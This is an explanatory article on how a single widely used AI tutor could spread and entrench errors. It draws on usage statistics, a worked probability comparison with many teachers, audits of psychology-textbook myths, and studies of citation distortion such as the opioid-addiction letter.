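# How errors spread when one AI tutor teaches millions of learners

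## What changes when many learners share one tutor

An AI tutor is a language model that a learner uses for explanations, practice questions or feedback. A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, following statistical patterns in the very large body of writing it was trained on. AI tutors include general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, when students use them for help with homework, and dedicated teaching products, such as Khanmigo from the non-profit Khan Academy.

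Students have always picked up mistakes from teachers and books, but AI tutors reduce the number of separate sources. One model may answer the same question in many thousands of classrooms, and a mistake in that model can reach all of them in much the same form. The mistake could then be unusually hard to get rid of because few people nearby have learned anything different, though it could also be unusually easy to fix because the developer has only one model to change.

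### Where an answer comes from

Most of what an AI tutor can state about photosynthesis or the French Revolution comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts its training text well. If a false claim is common in that text, training can make the model likely to repeat it to any learner, because they all use the same weights.

The tutor's behavior depends on the operator's instructions as well as the model's weights. The operator is whoever offers the model to learners, which could be a company, a ministry or sometimes a single teacher. Its instructions come before the learner's question in the model's input, and the learner usually can't see them. They might tell the model to give hints instead of full solutions. Khan Academy gives Khanmigo data on which skills a student has mastered and prompts it to offer a review of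 earlier skills when needed, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*.

Many tutors also draw on retrieved documents. Software searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. According to THE Journal's *Khan Academy Revamps Platform for School Districts* (2025), Khanmigo's guidance is "grounded in" Khan Academy's own teaching content. On a much smaller scale, OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) describes Doreen Mayrell, who teaches college algebra in Texas and builds customised versions of ChatGPT around her own notes and worked examples. A sign error in one of those examples could turn up in the tutor's answers, but only for her students.

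The last factor is chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, fragment of text), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose many students ask for the capital of Australia and, when it reaches the city's name, the model gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 10%. About one student in ten then gets the wrong city from the same tutor that gave the others the right one.

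Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, Sydney falls from 10% to about 1.2%. But if Sydney had started at 60%, the same setting would have raised it to about 69%, and with T close to zero nearly every student would read "Sydney". Reducing randomness therefore makes minority errors rarer, but it spreads an error to more students if the model already favors it.

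A mistake can spread further when it is in a model's weights, which are shared by every product that uses the model, than when it is in an operator's instructions for one product. For instance, new features in Khanmigo run on Google's Gemini models, according to Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice*. A student using those features and a student using Google's own chatbot may therefore see the same mistake, unless Khan Academy's instructions or documents override it.

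### Kinds of error

A systematic error is a false statement that the tutor gives nearly every time the question comes up, such as that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. A sporadic error appears in only some answers to the same question, as when a tutor gives 7 × 8 as 54 in one conversation out of fifty and as 56 in the rest. A student can usually expose a sporadic error by asking again in a new conversation, but asking again makes a systematic error more convincing, because the repeated answer looks like confirmation.

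A shared error is a wrong answer that several models give, or that one model gives to many learners. Chatbots from three companies might all say that the blood in human veins is blue, and a student who checked all three would become more confident in the wrong answer. Any systematic error in a popular tutor is also a shared error among its users.

An error is entrenched when people or texts go on repeating it after someone has corrected or refuted the original. For example, a teacher might copy the Great Wall claim from a tutor into a worksheet. Even if the developer fixes the tutor in March, the uncorrected worksheet could still go out to a new class every September.

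### How many learners use AI tutors

General chatbots account for most of the use. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. Most of them were not studying, but 140 million people a week were using it to understand concepts in mathematics and science, according to OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's back-to-school report shows that messages about classwork and homework in the United States peak at more than 460 million a week during the school year and stay above 180 million in summer.

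According to the same report, people hold as many as 70 million conversations a week with ChatGPT to test what they know. They were checking for misconceptions in 36% of the self-testing conversations that OpenAI analysed. These numbers suggest that in up to 25 million conversations a week, learners ask the tutor they learn from whether they have something wrong.

These are OpenAI's counts of its own traffic, and the company cautions that they do not establish how much of the use is productive practice. Surveys also find that many students use AI for schoolwork, though the results are less striking. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,458 US teenagers and their parents in September and October 2025 and found that 54% of the teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, as Angelo (2026) reported in *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*. Across the OECD, a group of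 mostly rich countries, about one 15-year-old in five uses AI for schoolwork almost daily, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, which draws on the 2025 round of the PISA school tests. A news report on the same round, *Teenagers' reading skills fall to record low*, gives 46% for use at least once a week.

Teaching products are used far less. Some 2.0 million people had access to Khanmigo at some point in the 2024–25 school year, according to Khan Academy's *Imagine a world where every learner thrives*. Khan Academy later reported that only around 15% of students with access engage with it, and that it averages 269,000 interactions per weekday, or about 1.3 million in a school week. ChatGPT's peak for American schoolwork is more than 300 times as high, a gap too wide to be explained by any difference in how the two organisations count. In Stanford SCALE's *AI Tutors Not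 Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Susanna Loeb, who directs a Stanford centre for research on tutoring, says of AI tutors in general that "the take-up is very low". So the tutor that most learners share is, for now, a general chatbot they chose themselves.

Governments are trying to change that. In Estonia, a national programme called AI Leap has brought ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, to more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, according to OpenAI's figures from May 2026. OpenAI also says that over a million students in Jordan "have engaged" Siraj, a government-backed AI assistant, though that could include students who opened it only once.

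El Salvador has the most ambitious plan. xAI (2025) announced in December that it would put its chatbot Grok into more than 5,000 public schools within two years, for over a million students. The national programme began with ten schools in 2024 and by October 2026 was expanding to 1,000, with a goal of about 500,000 students (Estrategia & Negocios, *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje*, 2026). *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) lists two other developers besides xAI, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, so the programme doesn't rely on a single supplier.

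The government in England has picked six companies to develop AI tutoring tools for schools (Computer Weekly, *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*, 2026). The researcher Ben Williamson says the policy is meant to produce "a standardized model of AI tutoring" for schools nationwide, in an article discussed in Downes's *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (2026). Williamson is wary of the plan, arguing that a national standard conflicts with the idea that AI may be a contested technology that needs wider democratic debate. Tutors built to a common standard could still use several different language models.

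The assumption that everyone shares one tutor is therefore a simplification, but perhaps less of one than the number of products suggests, because several products can run on the same model. Teachers use the models too, so a student who has never opened a chatbot may still be learning from one. OpenAI counted 800,000 messages about lesson planning between January and mid-July 2026.

### Ten thousand teachers against one tutor

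Replacing many teachers with one equally accurate tutor does not change the expected number of misled learners. Suppose 10,000 teachers have 100 learners each, a million in all. On some point, such as the cause of the seasons, each teacher independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, and learners believe what they are taught. The expected number of misled learners is 10,000 × 0.01 × 100 = 10,000. If one tutor with a 1% chance of a systematic error on that point replaces the teachers, the expected number is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.

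Both arrangements mislead 10,000 learners on average, but the likely outcomes are very different. About 100 of the 10,000 teachers will be wrong, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or roughly 10. Each teaches 100 learners, so there is about a 95% chance that between 8,000 and 12,000 learners will be misled. With the single tutor, there is a 99% chance that no learners are misled and a 1% chance that all million are.

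A tutor that is "wrong 1% of the time" might also make errors sporadically, so that each learner separately has a 1% chance of a bad answer. The table compares the three cases.

| Arrangement | Expected misled learners | Standard deviation | Chance of no misled learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent teachers | 10,000 | about 1,000 | practically zero |
| One tutor, systematic error | 10,000 | about 99,500 | 99% |
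| One tutor, sporadic error | 10,000 | about 100 | practically zero |

A test that reports only a tutor's overall error rate cannot distinguish the last two rows. But nearly all of a misled learner's classmates have the right answer when the error is sporadic, and none do when it is systematic.

The main drawback of sharing one tutor is that learners can't discover its errors by comparing notes with each other. Any correction has to come from outside the group, from a parent, an older textbook or a teacher who learned the subject some other way. When one of the 10,000 teachers is wrong, a learner from that class who compares notes with someone from another class has a 99% chance of hearing the right answer.

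If a curriculum contains 1,000 points and the tutor has an independent 1% chance of being wrong on each, it will be wrong on about ten. The chance that it is right on all 1,000 is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Each learner ends up with around ten false beliefs whether learners have separate tutors or share one, but learners who share a tutor all end up with the same ten.

The assumption doing most of the work is that teachers err independently. They don't, of course. They train at the same colleges and teach from the same books. If the correlation between any two teachers' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of misled learners becomes

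1,000,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99 × (1/10,000 + 0.9999ρ)).

This gives about 1,000 when ρ = 0, as in the table, and 99,500 when ρ = 1, as with the single tutor. A correlation of only 0.1 gives about 31,500. Teachers already share many mistakes, so switching from them to an AI tutor changes less than the simple example suggests.

Concentration can also make errors easier to find and correct. Suppose one misled learner in 10,000 discovers the mistake and reports it. If the single tutor is wrong, a million misled learners send one company about 100 reports of the same error, and the company can then correct the answer for everyone. The 10,000 learners misled by separate teachers produce about one report, and acting on it corrects the error in one class out of a hundred. The reporting rate is invented, and it may well be lower where no classmate has the right answer to prompt a doubt. The comparison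 depends largely on how much lower it is.

The example sets both error rates at 1%, so it gives no reason to think that AI tutors make more errors than teachers. A tutor with a 0.2% chance of error would mislead 2,000 learners on average, a fifth as many as the teachers, but there would still be a one in 500 chance that all million learners are wrong together. People who care only about the average number of false beliefs should prefer that tutor, but those who worry that no one would be left who could object to an error might hesitate.

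Choosing between them requires evidence on quantities that are only assumed in the example. These are how often tutors err, how much of that error is systematic, and how fast developers correct an error once it is out. Evidence is also needed on whether learners notice wrong answers and, if they don't, whether they repeat them to friends or copy them into worksheets and websites, where a fix to the tutor can't reach them.

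## What audits of textbooks show about long-lived myths

Textbooks provide a long record of what happens to a widely taught error after someone refutes it. Editions are dated, so researchers can check whether those published after the refutation still contain the error. Several researchers have audited sets of current textbooks by reading each book's coverage of a chosen topic and counting the faults. Much of this work concerns introductory psychology.

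### Two audits of introductory psychology

Ferguson, Brown and Torres, psychologists at Stetson University and Texas A&M International University, examined 24 best-selling American textbooks in the editions available in 2012. They chose seven research areas they regarded as contested and checked whether the books gave only one side or made the evidence look firmer than it was. They also checked how the books handled several popular myths. The table gives their results as Jarrett (2016) reported them in *Introductory psychology textbooks accused of spreading myths and liberal-leaning bias*.

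| Topic | Fault that the auditors counted | Share of the 24 books |
|---|---|---|
| Violent media; stereotype threat | one-sided account | half or more |
| Multiple intelligences; spanking | one-sided account | a third |
| Evolutionary theories of mate choice | one-sided account | a quarter (a fifth left them out) |
| Antidepressants | no treatment of the controversy | a quarter |
| Murder of Kitty Genovese | myth repeated | nearly half |
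| People use 10% of their brains; Mozart makes listeners smarter | myth not challenged | nearly three quarters |
| Paul Broca's work on speech and the brain | too much credit to Broca | 70% |

(Stereotype threat is the idea that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group.) Only some of these faults are false statements. A book that never mentions the Mozart myth fails to challenge it, but doesn't teach students anything untrue. The Genovese figure is the most useful for studying entrenched errors, because nearly half the books repeated as fact a story that psychologists had refuted in 2007.

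*Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up by Brown and Ferguson. In the spring of 2018, they asked 393 psychology professors across the United States to list up to ten areas that introductory textbooks covered badly. Only 34 replied. Brown and Ferguson took eleven topics from the answers, including the Genovese murder, video game violence, corporal punishment and Phineas Gage, a railroad worker who survived a metal rod through the brain. Textbook authors often write that the accident permanently destroyed Gage's personality and leave out that he later recovered enough to drive a stagecoach.

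Two raters independently scored the coverage of these topics in 16 books available in 2018, from 1 (topic absent) to 4 (free of bias). In 2023 they did the same with 18 newer books. On a contested question, bias meant presenting one side as undisputed fact, and on a historical one it meant presenting a known falsehood as a real event. An average score would be hard to interpret because a book that omits a topic scores lower than one with a badly slanted account of it.

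The raters found a high degree of bias in the 2018 books, especially on classic experiments and sensitive social issues. By 2023, coverage of the Genovese murder and video games had improved, but coverage of corporal punishment and brain plasticity (the brain's ability to change with experience) had become more biased. Brown thinks things have improved somewhat over ten years. Still, errors remained common even after researchers had clearly identified the problem in print, according to the study's abstract, which Stewart-Williams quotes in *Misinformation in Intro Psych Textbooks*.

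Changes on a single topic could partly reflect which books were sampled. If half of all books are biased on a topic in both years, the difference in the share of biased books between a sample of 16 and a sample of 18 has a standard error of √(0.25/16 + 0.25/18), or about 17 percentage points. Chance alone could then easily produce a swing of less than about 34 points. Chance matters less if Brown and Ferguson read nearly every book on the market.

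Many publishers had dealt with a disputed topic by removing it. Omission reduces the number of students who read a myth, but it can make coverage look more accurate than it is. Suppose ten books tell a story and eight get it wrong. Five years later, only five tell it and four get it wrong. Half as many books contain the myth, but 80% of those that tell the story still get it wrong. Omission also doesn't correct the myth for students who hear it from a teacher or a film, and Brown and Ferguson call it a missed opportunity to show how science changes. It would suit an AI tutor poorly, since learners choose what to ask about.

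Brown thinks the biggest limitation is that the ratings depend on the judgement of two psychology professors. Ferguson also has a stake in one of the disputes, having published research sceptical of the link between violent games and aggression. When Ferguson and Brown report that coverage of video games has improved, they partly mean that it has moved towards Ferguson's position. Readers who think the link is real might score the same passages the opposite way. Historical myths can be judged more reliably, because court records and letters don't depend on a rater's view of the science.

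Neither audit can give an overall error rate, because the topics were chosen for being troublesome. Suppose a textbook makes 1,000 separate points and is wrong only on the eleven that Brown and Ferguson picked. It would fail on every topic in their audit and still be right on 98.9% of its points.

Russell Warne, Jessica Hill and Mayson Astle used a firmer standard to study how textbooks cover intelligence. They compared the relevant sections of 29 books with published summaries that had wide support among experts, and found at least one inaccuracy in 23 of the books, or 79%, according to Utah Valley University's *New UVU Research Examines Inaccuracies in Psychology Textbooks*. The error rate per statement could still be fairly low. If a section makes 50 statements and each independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

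### Famous experiments without their critics

A book can also mislead students even if every sentence in it is true. Richard Griggs, a psychologist at the University of Florida, has examined how textbooks cover several famous experiments, including the Stanford Prison Experiment. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo had 24 college students act as guards and prisoners in a mock prison. He ended the study after six days instead of two weeks because guards were abusing prisoners. Zimbardo concluded that a bad situation can turn ordinary people cruel.

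Critics object that Zimbardo, who acted as the prison's superintendent, gave the guards clear guidance on how to behave, and that even so only a third of them abused prisoners. *Intro to psychology textbooks gloss over criticisms of Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment* (Dolan, 2014) reports that the psychologist Erich Fromm took this as evidence of how hard it is to make people sadistic. In 2002 Steve Reicher and Alex Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC but deliberately gave the guards no such guidance, and the prisoners banded together and overthrew the guards.

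Griggs looked for these objections in 13 leading introductory textbooks. Eleven covered the experiment, in one to seven paragraphs. Five of the eleven contained no criticism, and the other six had very little, most of it about ethics. Jarrett (2014) reports in *Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment left out of psychology textbooks* that nine had photographs, but only two mentioned the BBC study and only one gave a scholarly reference to a critique. Fromm had published the objection about the guards in 1973, about four decades before Griggs read the books. Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, also complained that most textbook authors had ignored the criticisms.

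Griggs found a more surprising pattern in textbook coverage of Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Asch asked people to judge which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors in 36.8% of their responses. 75% of participants conformed at least once, and 95% resisted at least once.

Of 20 recent textbooks, 14 reported that 36.8% of answers in Asch's conformity experiments followed the group's wrong answer, but only one reported that 63.2% did not, according to Jarrett (2015), in *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased*. Sixteen reported that 75% of participants conformed at least once, and none reported that 95% resisted at least once. The figures are all correct, so a line-by-line check of the books would find no errors in them. A test that scores an AI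 tutor's statements one at a time as true or false would miss the same kind of one-sided selection.

An earlier analysis of textbooks from the 1950s to the 1980s found slanted coverage of Asch. Griggs's comparison suggests that the slant has grown since then, so decades of new editions did not bring the account closer to the data.

### The 38 witnesses

Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York, early on March 13, 1964. Two weeks later, Martin Gansberg wrote on the front page of the *New York Times* that 38 citizens had watched the killer stab her in three separate attacks over more than half an hour, and that none of them had phoned the police during the assault. The story prompted the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley to begin their experiments on the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to help when others are present.

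Evidence against Gansberg's version was available within three months. Five people from the surrounding apartments testified at Moseley's trial that June. Three had seen Moseley and Genovese together, but none reported seeing the stabbing. One, Robert Mozer, had shouted at Moseley, who ran off. Genovese then got up and walked out of sight around the building. Moseley came back and killed her in a stairwell that none of the trial witnesses could see.

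The fullest refutation came 43 years later from Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*. They drew on the trial transcripts and on research by a local lawyer, Joseph De May, and found no evidence that 38 people watched or that the witnesses did nothing. A former police officer, who was 15 at the time, swore that his father phoned the police after the first attack. According to Charles Skoller, then an assistant district attorney, a neighbor named Sophie Farrar also phoned them, then rushed to Genovese's side. Skoller, who was not trying to excuse the neighborhood, thought more than 38 people might have heard the screams, but investigators found only about half a dozen usable witnesses who saw what was happening.

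Manning and colleagues also read ten popular undergraduate textbooks, in editions from 1986 to 2005, and found the Genovese story in all of them. In every version, nobody intervened or called the police until Genovese was dead. A *Daily News* reporter, John Melia, had already questioned the number of witnesses in 1984, and the *Times* itself published a sceptical account in 2004.

The story appears in the counted editions from 1986 until at least 2012, five years after the refutation. Revision schedules explain part of that delay. Authors typically revise an introductory textbook every three years, so a correction that comes out just after an edition goes to press has to wait for the next one. But most of the 24 books that Ferguson, Brown and Torres read should have had at least one revision since 2007, and nearly half still contained the myth. The *Times* added an editor's note to the original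 article in 2016.

Some authors have corrected the story only in part. In a photo caption in one of Macmillan's textbooks, they concede that there may have been fewer than 38 witnesses and that some couldn't have seen the attacks, but assure students that "the essential story is true" because no one stepped forward to help. That claim is hard to reconcile with Skoller's account of Farrar. Lumen Learning's online chapter *The Bystander Effect and Altruism* first asks students why they think "no one helped in any way" and explains only afterwards that the newspaper got the story wrong.

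Latané has defended the story's place in psychology, replying to a critic that the precise number of witnesses is a truth with a small "t" (Macmillan Learning, 2014). His reply is reasonable as a defense of the bystander effect, which rests on experiments, but weaker as a defense of the story. Manning and colleagues agree that their findings leave the effect intact, but they argue that the story's picture of a paralysed crowd made psychologists slow to study how groups can encourage people to help. If they are right, a false illustration can do damage even when the principle it illustrates is sound.

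### The tongue map

The tongue map, which puts sweet at the tip, bitter at the back, and salty and sour along the sides, began with reliable data. In 1901 the German researcher David Hänig published measurements of the weakest sweet, salty, sour and bitter solutions that people could detect at points around the edge of the tongue. Sensitivity varied somewhat from place to place, but people could taste all four at every point.

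In a 1942 history of research on the senses, the psychologist Edwin Boring redrew Hänig's results as a graph that did not show how small the differences were. For example, suppose people can detect a 1.0% sugar solution at the tip of the tongue and need 1.2% at the back. If the graph's axis runs only from the lowest sensitivity to the highest, the back of the tongue appears to have zero sensitivity. A textbook author who takes that zero literally will draw a tongue that can taste sugar only at the tip.

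Virginia Collings measured the thresholds again in 1974 and found that the differences were real but small. In 2001, the taste researchers David Smith and Robert Margolskee complained in *Scientific American* that textbooks still commonly contained the map, 27 years after Collings's study and 59 after Boring's graph. In 2006, Jayaram Chandrashekar and colleagues were still correcting the popular belief in a map in their *Nature* review of the molecular evidence. They reported that all areas of the tongue with taste buds respond to all the basic tastes.

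The dates for the tongue map are less exact than those for the Genovese story because Smith and Margolskee gave an impression rather than a count of editions. But the map lasted for decades even though any pupil could have tested it with a pinch of salt. This is a reason to doubt that learners will catch a tutor's errors just because the facts are easy to check.

### How books come to share a mistake

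Introductory textbooks cover far more than any author can know well. Griggs points out that they deal with hundreds of topics and cite thousands of references. Weiten and Wight, in *Portraits of a Discipline*, quote a textbook author who concluded that "no one person can hope to have the necessary familiarity with the whole". The tongue map may well be an error that textbook authors repeat for this reason, since few of them specialise in taste.

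Lack of specialist knowledge can't explain every error, though. Psychologists routinely use statistical significance to measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. *Failing Grade*, an audit of 30 introductory psychology textbooks, found that 89% of those that defined or explained the term did so incorrectly. Many psychology professors misunderstand it too, so a colleague who reviewed the manuscript might well have missed the mistake.

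Authors who have no time to read the original studies rely on other people's summaries. The historian of psychology Ben Harris made this point in 1979 about Little Albert, an infant whom John Watson and Rosalie Rayner tried to condition to feel fear. Manning and colleagues think something similar happened with the Genovese story, with later authors repeating the version in earlier books. The result is a citation chain, in which each text relies on an earlier one instead of the original data.

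All ten books repeated the Genovese story, which fits this explanation. If each author had independently had an even chance of repeating it, the chance of all ten doing so would have been about 1 in 1,000. The authors might have copied from one another or all relied on Gansberg's article, but the shared mistake alone doesn't show which.

Odd details are better evidence of copying. For example, Jarrett's report on the 24-book audit gives the number of Genovese witnesses as 33, apparently by mistake. If a later textbook also gave 33, its author would almost certainly have taken the number from Jarrett, directly or indirectly.

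The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould noticed that many textbooks compared the size of the earliest known horse to a fox terrier, and he investigated why in his essay "The Case of the Creeping Fox Terrier Clone". Authors working independently would have chosen different animals, and few of their readers probably knew how big a fox terrier is. Gould traced the comparison to Henry Fairfield Osborn, a palaeontologist writing in the early twentieth century, and concluded that authors had been copying it from one another ever since.

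Textbook authors who copy tend to make the same errors, much as teachers with the same training do, so several textbooks are more like a single tutor than they seem. A student who checked the Genovese story in a second textbook in 2005 would probably have found the same story there.

Mistakes spread through copying, but authors also choose what to copy, and they seem to prefer a good story. In the 2015 documentary *The Witness*, a reporter is said to have asked Gansberg in 1964 why the article left out that witnesses hadn't realised a murder was taking place. Gansberg replied, "It would have ruined the story." Textbook authors may leave out caveats for the same reason. Griggs and a colleague, Whitehead, suggested this after finding that textbooks gave more and more pages to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments without adequately covering the criticisms, The Psychologist reported. Since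 the coverage was growing, lack of space is a poor explanation for neglecting the criticisms.

In *Indoctrination in Introduction to Psychology*, Bartels considers political bias as another cause. It might help explain one-sided accounts of stereotype threat, but it can hardly explain the tongue map or the confusion over statistical significance. All of these explanations are partly guesswork. Griggs, for example, did not ask textbook authors why they had left out the criticism.

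Teachers help keep familiar material in print because they choose their classes' textbooks. The psychologist Peter Gray left the prison experiment out of his introductory textbook, and he recalls in *Why Zimbardo's Prison Experiment Isn't in My Textbook* that professors who taught from the book often asked why. James Kalat, another textbook author, writes of "the inertia of introductory textbooks" in an article from the Association for Psychological Science. A post from Macmillan Learning describes how teachers become attached to such material. A teacher finds a lot of history in the assigned textbook's personality chapter and lectures on it every term for years. By the time researchers ask authors to cut that history, the teacher has come to believe students should know it.

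Some teachers correct the textbook in class. In 2015, 117 American instructors answered a survey about how they taught the prison experiment. Of the 99 who covered it, more than a third discussed the guidance that Zimbardo gave the guards, which most textbooks omit. But a fifth raised none of the main criticisms, and only 5% presented the conflicting results of the BBC study. Only about 7% assigned any reading on the experiment beyond the textbook.

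## What citation networks show about claims without evidence

Textbook authors rarely say where they got a familiar story, so auditors have to infer copying from odd details like the fox terrier. Journal articles are expected to cite a source for each factual claim, so researchers can trace a claim from paper to paper and find out how much evidence it started with.

A citation network maps these references, with each paper as a point and each citation as an arrow from one paper to another. A map of every reference shows which papers are famous but shows little about why people believe a particular claim. To study one claim, researchers collect all the papers that mention it and copy out the relevant statements. They draw arrows only for the references given in support of those statements, and note whether each statement endorses the claim or casts doubt on it. Finally, they read the papers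 to see which contain data.

### One claim about muscle disease

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) mapped how papers cited a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed whether beta amyloid or two related molecules were abnormally present in patients' muscle. Of the 675 citations on this question in those papers, 636 supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical. A colleague checked the information extracted from 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

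Greenberg compared ten papers that reported experiments. The four that supported the claim all came from the same laboratory, two of them probably described mostly the same data, and none gave figures for how many muscle fibres were affected. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

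Of the 214 later citations of these experiments, 94% were to the four supportive papers, an average of about 50 for each supportive paper and two for each critical one. Greenberg calls this citation bias. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain it, because two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones. In one of those two papers, the researchers reported that immune cells produce beta amyloid in every inflammatory muscle disease they examined. They never cited that finding again, though they cited other experiments on beta amyloid 104 times.

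Citation bias can occur without bad faith. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop recalls regularly citing three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. For a year or two, Bishop's talks on the subject left out a fourth study with very different results, even though Bishop knew it well and had collaborated with its authors. Greenberg adds that researchers have little more to say about something they looked for and didn't find, so negative results tend to drop out of the discussion.

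To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg ranked the papers with a method that search engines use to find authoritative web pages. All ten top papers supported the claim, and six of them contained no data on it. Greenberg then simulated a network in which everyone who cited supportive findings also cited the equivalent critical findings available at the time. In that network, five of the six neglected papers joined the top group.

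### How 675 citations became 220,553 paths

Amplification is growth in the number of texts that support a claim without adding data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations in Greenberg's network grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive citation paths, or chains of papers that each cite the next, grew 777-fold to 220,553.

The number of citation paths leading back to an experiment can grow much faster than the number of papers. Suppose three review articles cite one experiment. The next year, three new papers each cite all three reviews, and each year after that, three more each cite all three papers from the year before, until there are five layers. These 15 papers contain 39 citations, which form 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 paths back to the same single experiment.

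In the myositis network, 63% of all paths ran through a single review article, and 95% ran through one or more of four reviews by the same research group. None of the four reported experiments on the claim. There were 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones, but comparing these totals exaggerates the imbalance because the number of paths multiplies as papers cite one another. The ratio of supportive to critical citations, about 30 to 1, is a fairer measure and still very lopsided.

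Greenberg objects to citing a review only when authors use it as support for an experimental result that someone else reported. A reader who finds ten such papers may think ten groups have confirmed the result, when all ten groups have read the same review.

### How a hypothesis became a fact

Greenberg uses "invention" for several ways citations can create a fact that nobody has established. In the clearest example, some researchers proposed that beta amyloid builds up before anything else goes wrong in the muscle, which would make it a plausible cause of the disease. In one of the early papers, they wrote that the deposits "may represent early changes". Other authors later cited that paper when stating that the deposits' appearance "precedes vacuolization in IBM muscle fibers", meaning that it comes before holes form in patients' muscle. No one had done an experiment in between to justify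 dropping the "may".

Greenberg found 27 papers that stated this idea as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, with 37 citations to back it up. Nine of those citations led to papers that didn't mention the order of events. Greenberg calls these dead end citations.

Citation diversion, which means citing a source for something it doesn't support, can also turn contrary evidence into support. One laboratory found no beta amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation. Greenberg allows that "confirmed" is perhaps open to interpretation. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths.

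Greenberg also obtained nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and found citation bias or invention in eight. In one, the applicants justified their focus on beta amyloid by stating as fact that it builds up early.

None of this shows that the claim is false. Greenberg ran no experiments on muscle, and researchers can cite a true claim just as carelessly. One network also can't show how common the pattern is. However, *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes something similar among 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Their authors cited each other heavily, but a paper questioning whether the operation works received only two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol* reports that papers linking bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, to health harms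 were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not.

*MyCites* (Hosseini, Eve and colleagues, 2020) reports a meta-analysis of 28 studies covering 7,321 citations in medical journals. Of these citations, 11.9% seriously misrepresented the source and another 11.5% contained minor errors. If a claim passed through five papers, each relying on the one before, and major errors occurred independently at that rate, it would have about a 53% chance (0.881⁵) of arriving without one. Readers seldom catch these errors. *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* (Ngatuvai, Autrey and colleagues, 2021) mentions a survey in which only 4% of published scientists said they regularly check the citations in articles they read.

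### A five-sentence letter about addiction

The best-known case of citation diversion began with a finding that may well have been accurate. Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, about one for every 3,000 people given the drugs. They concluded in a five-sentence letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980 that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reprints the letter and notes that it gives no details about doses or methods.

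Few people seem to have noticed the letter at first. The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter* gives the journalist Sam Quinones's account, in which the letter began to spread after a 1986 paper in the journal *Pain* cited it. Others then repeated the finding, often without mentioning that the patients were in hospital. That omission changes the meaning considerably, because a hospital patient may take an opioid for a few days under supervision, while someone with chronic back pain may take one at home for years.

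David Juurlink and four colleagues in Toronto counted 608 citations of the letter up to March 30, 2017. According to The Daily Beast's *How a Doctor's Letter Kicked Off America's Opioid and Heroin Crisis*, 439 articles (72.2%) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 491 (80.8%) did not say that the patients were in hospital. At least 439 + 491 − 608 = 322 articles, more than half the total, must have done both, leaving out the fact that most limits what the letter can show.

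Some writers went much further than Porter and Jick. In a 1998 article, for example, one group wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". In 2014, others were still describing Porter and Jick's letter as a study.

Citations of the letter rose sharply after OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, was introduced in 1995. They more than doubled in 1996, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. In 2017, 37 years after the letter appeared, the journal added a note above it, warning readers "for reasons of public health" that authors had cited it "heavily and uncritically" as evidence that addiction is rare. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, call this step unprecedented.

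Juurlink and colleagues believe that this pattern of citation contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about addiction. Juurlink told CBS News that the letter was the "key bit of literature" that helped manufacturers convince front-line doctors. Their citation count shows what authors wrote in journals, but not how many doctors read those articles or prescribed differently because of them. The timing doesn't establish whether the citations affected prescribing either, since the marketing of OxyContin could have increased both. In 2007 the drug's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges of misleading doctors about the risk of addiction, so doctors also got false reassurance directly from the company.

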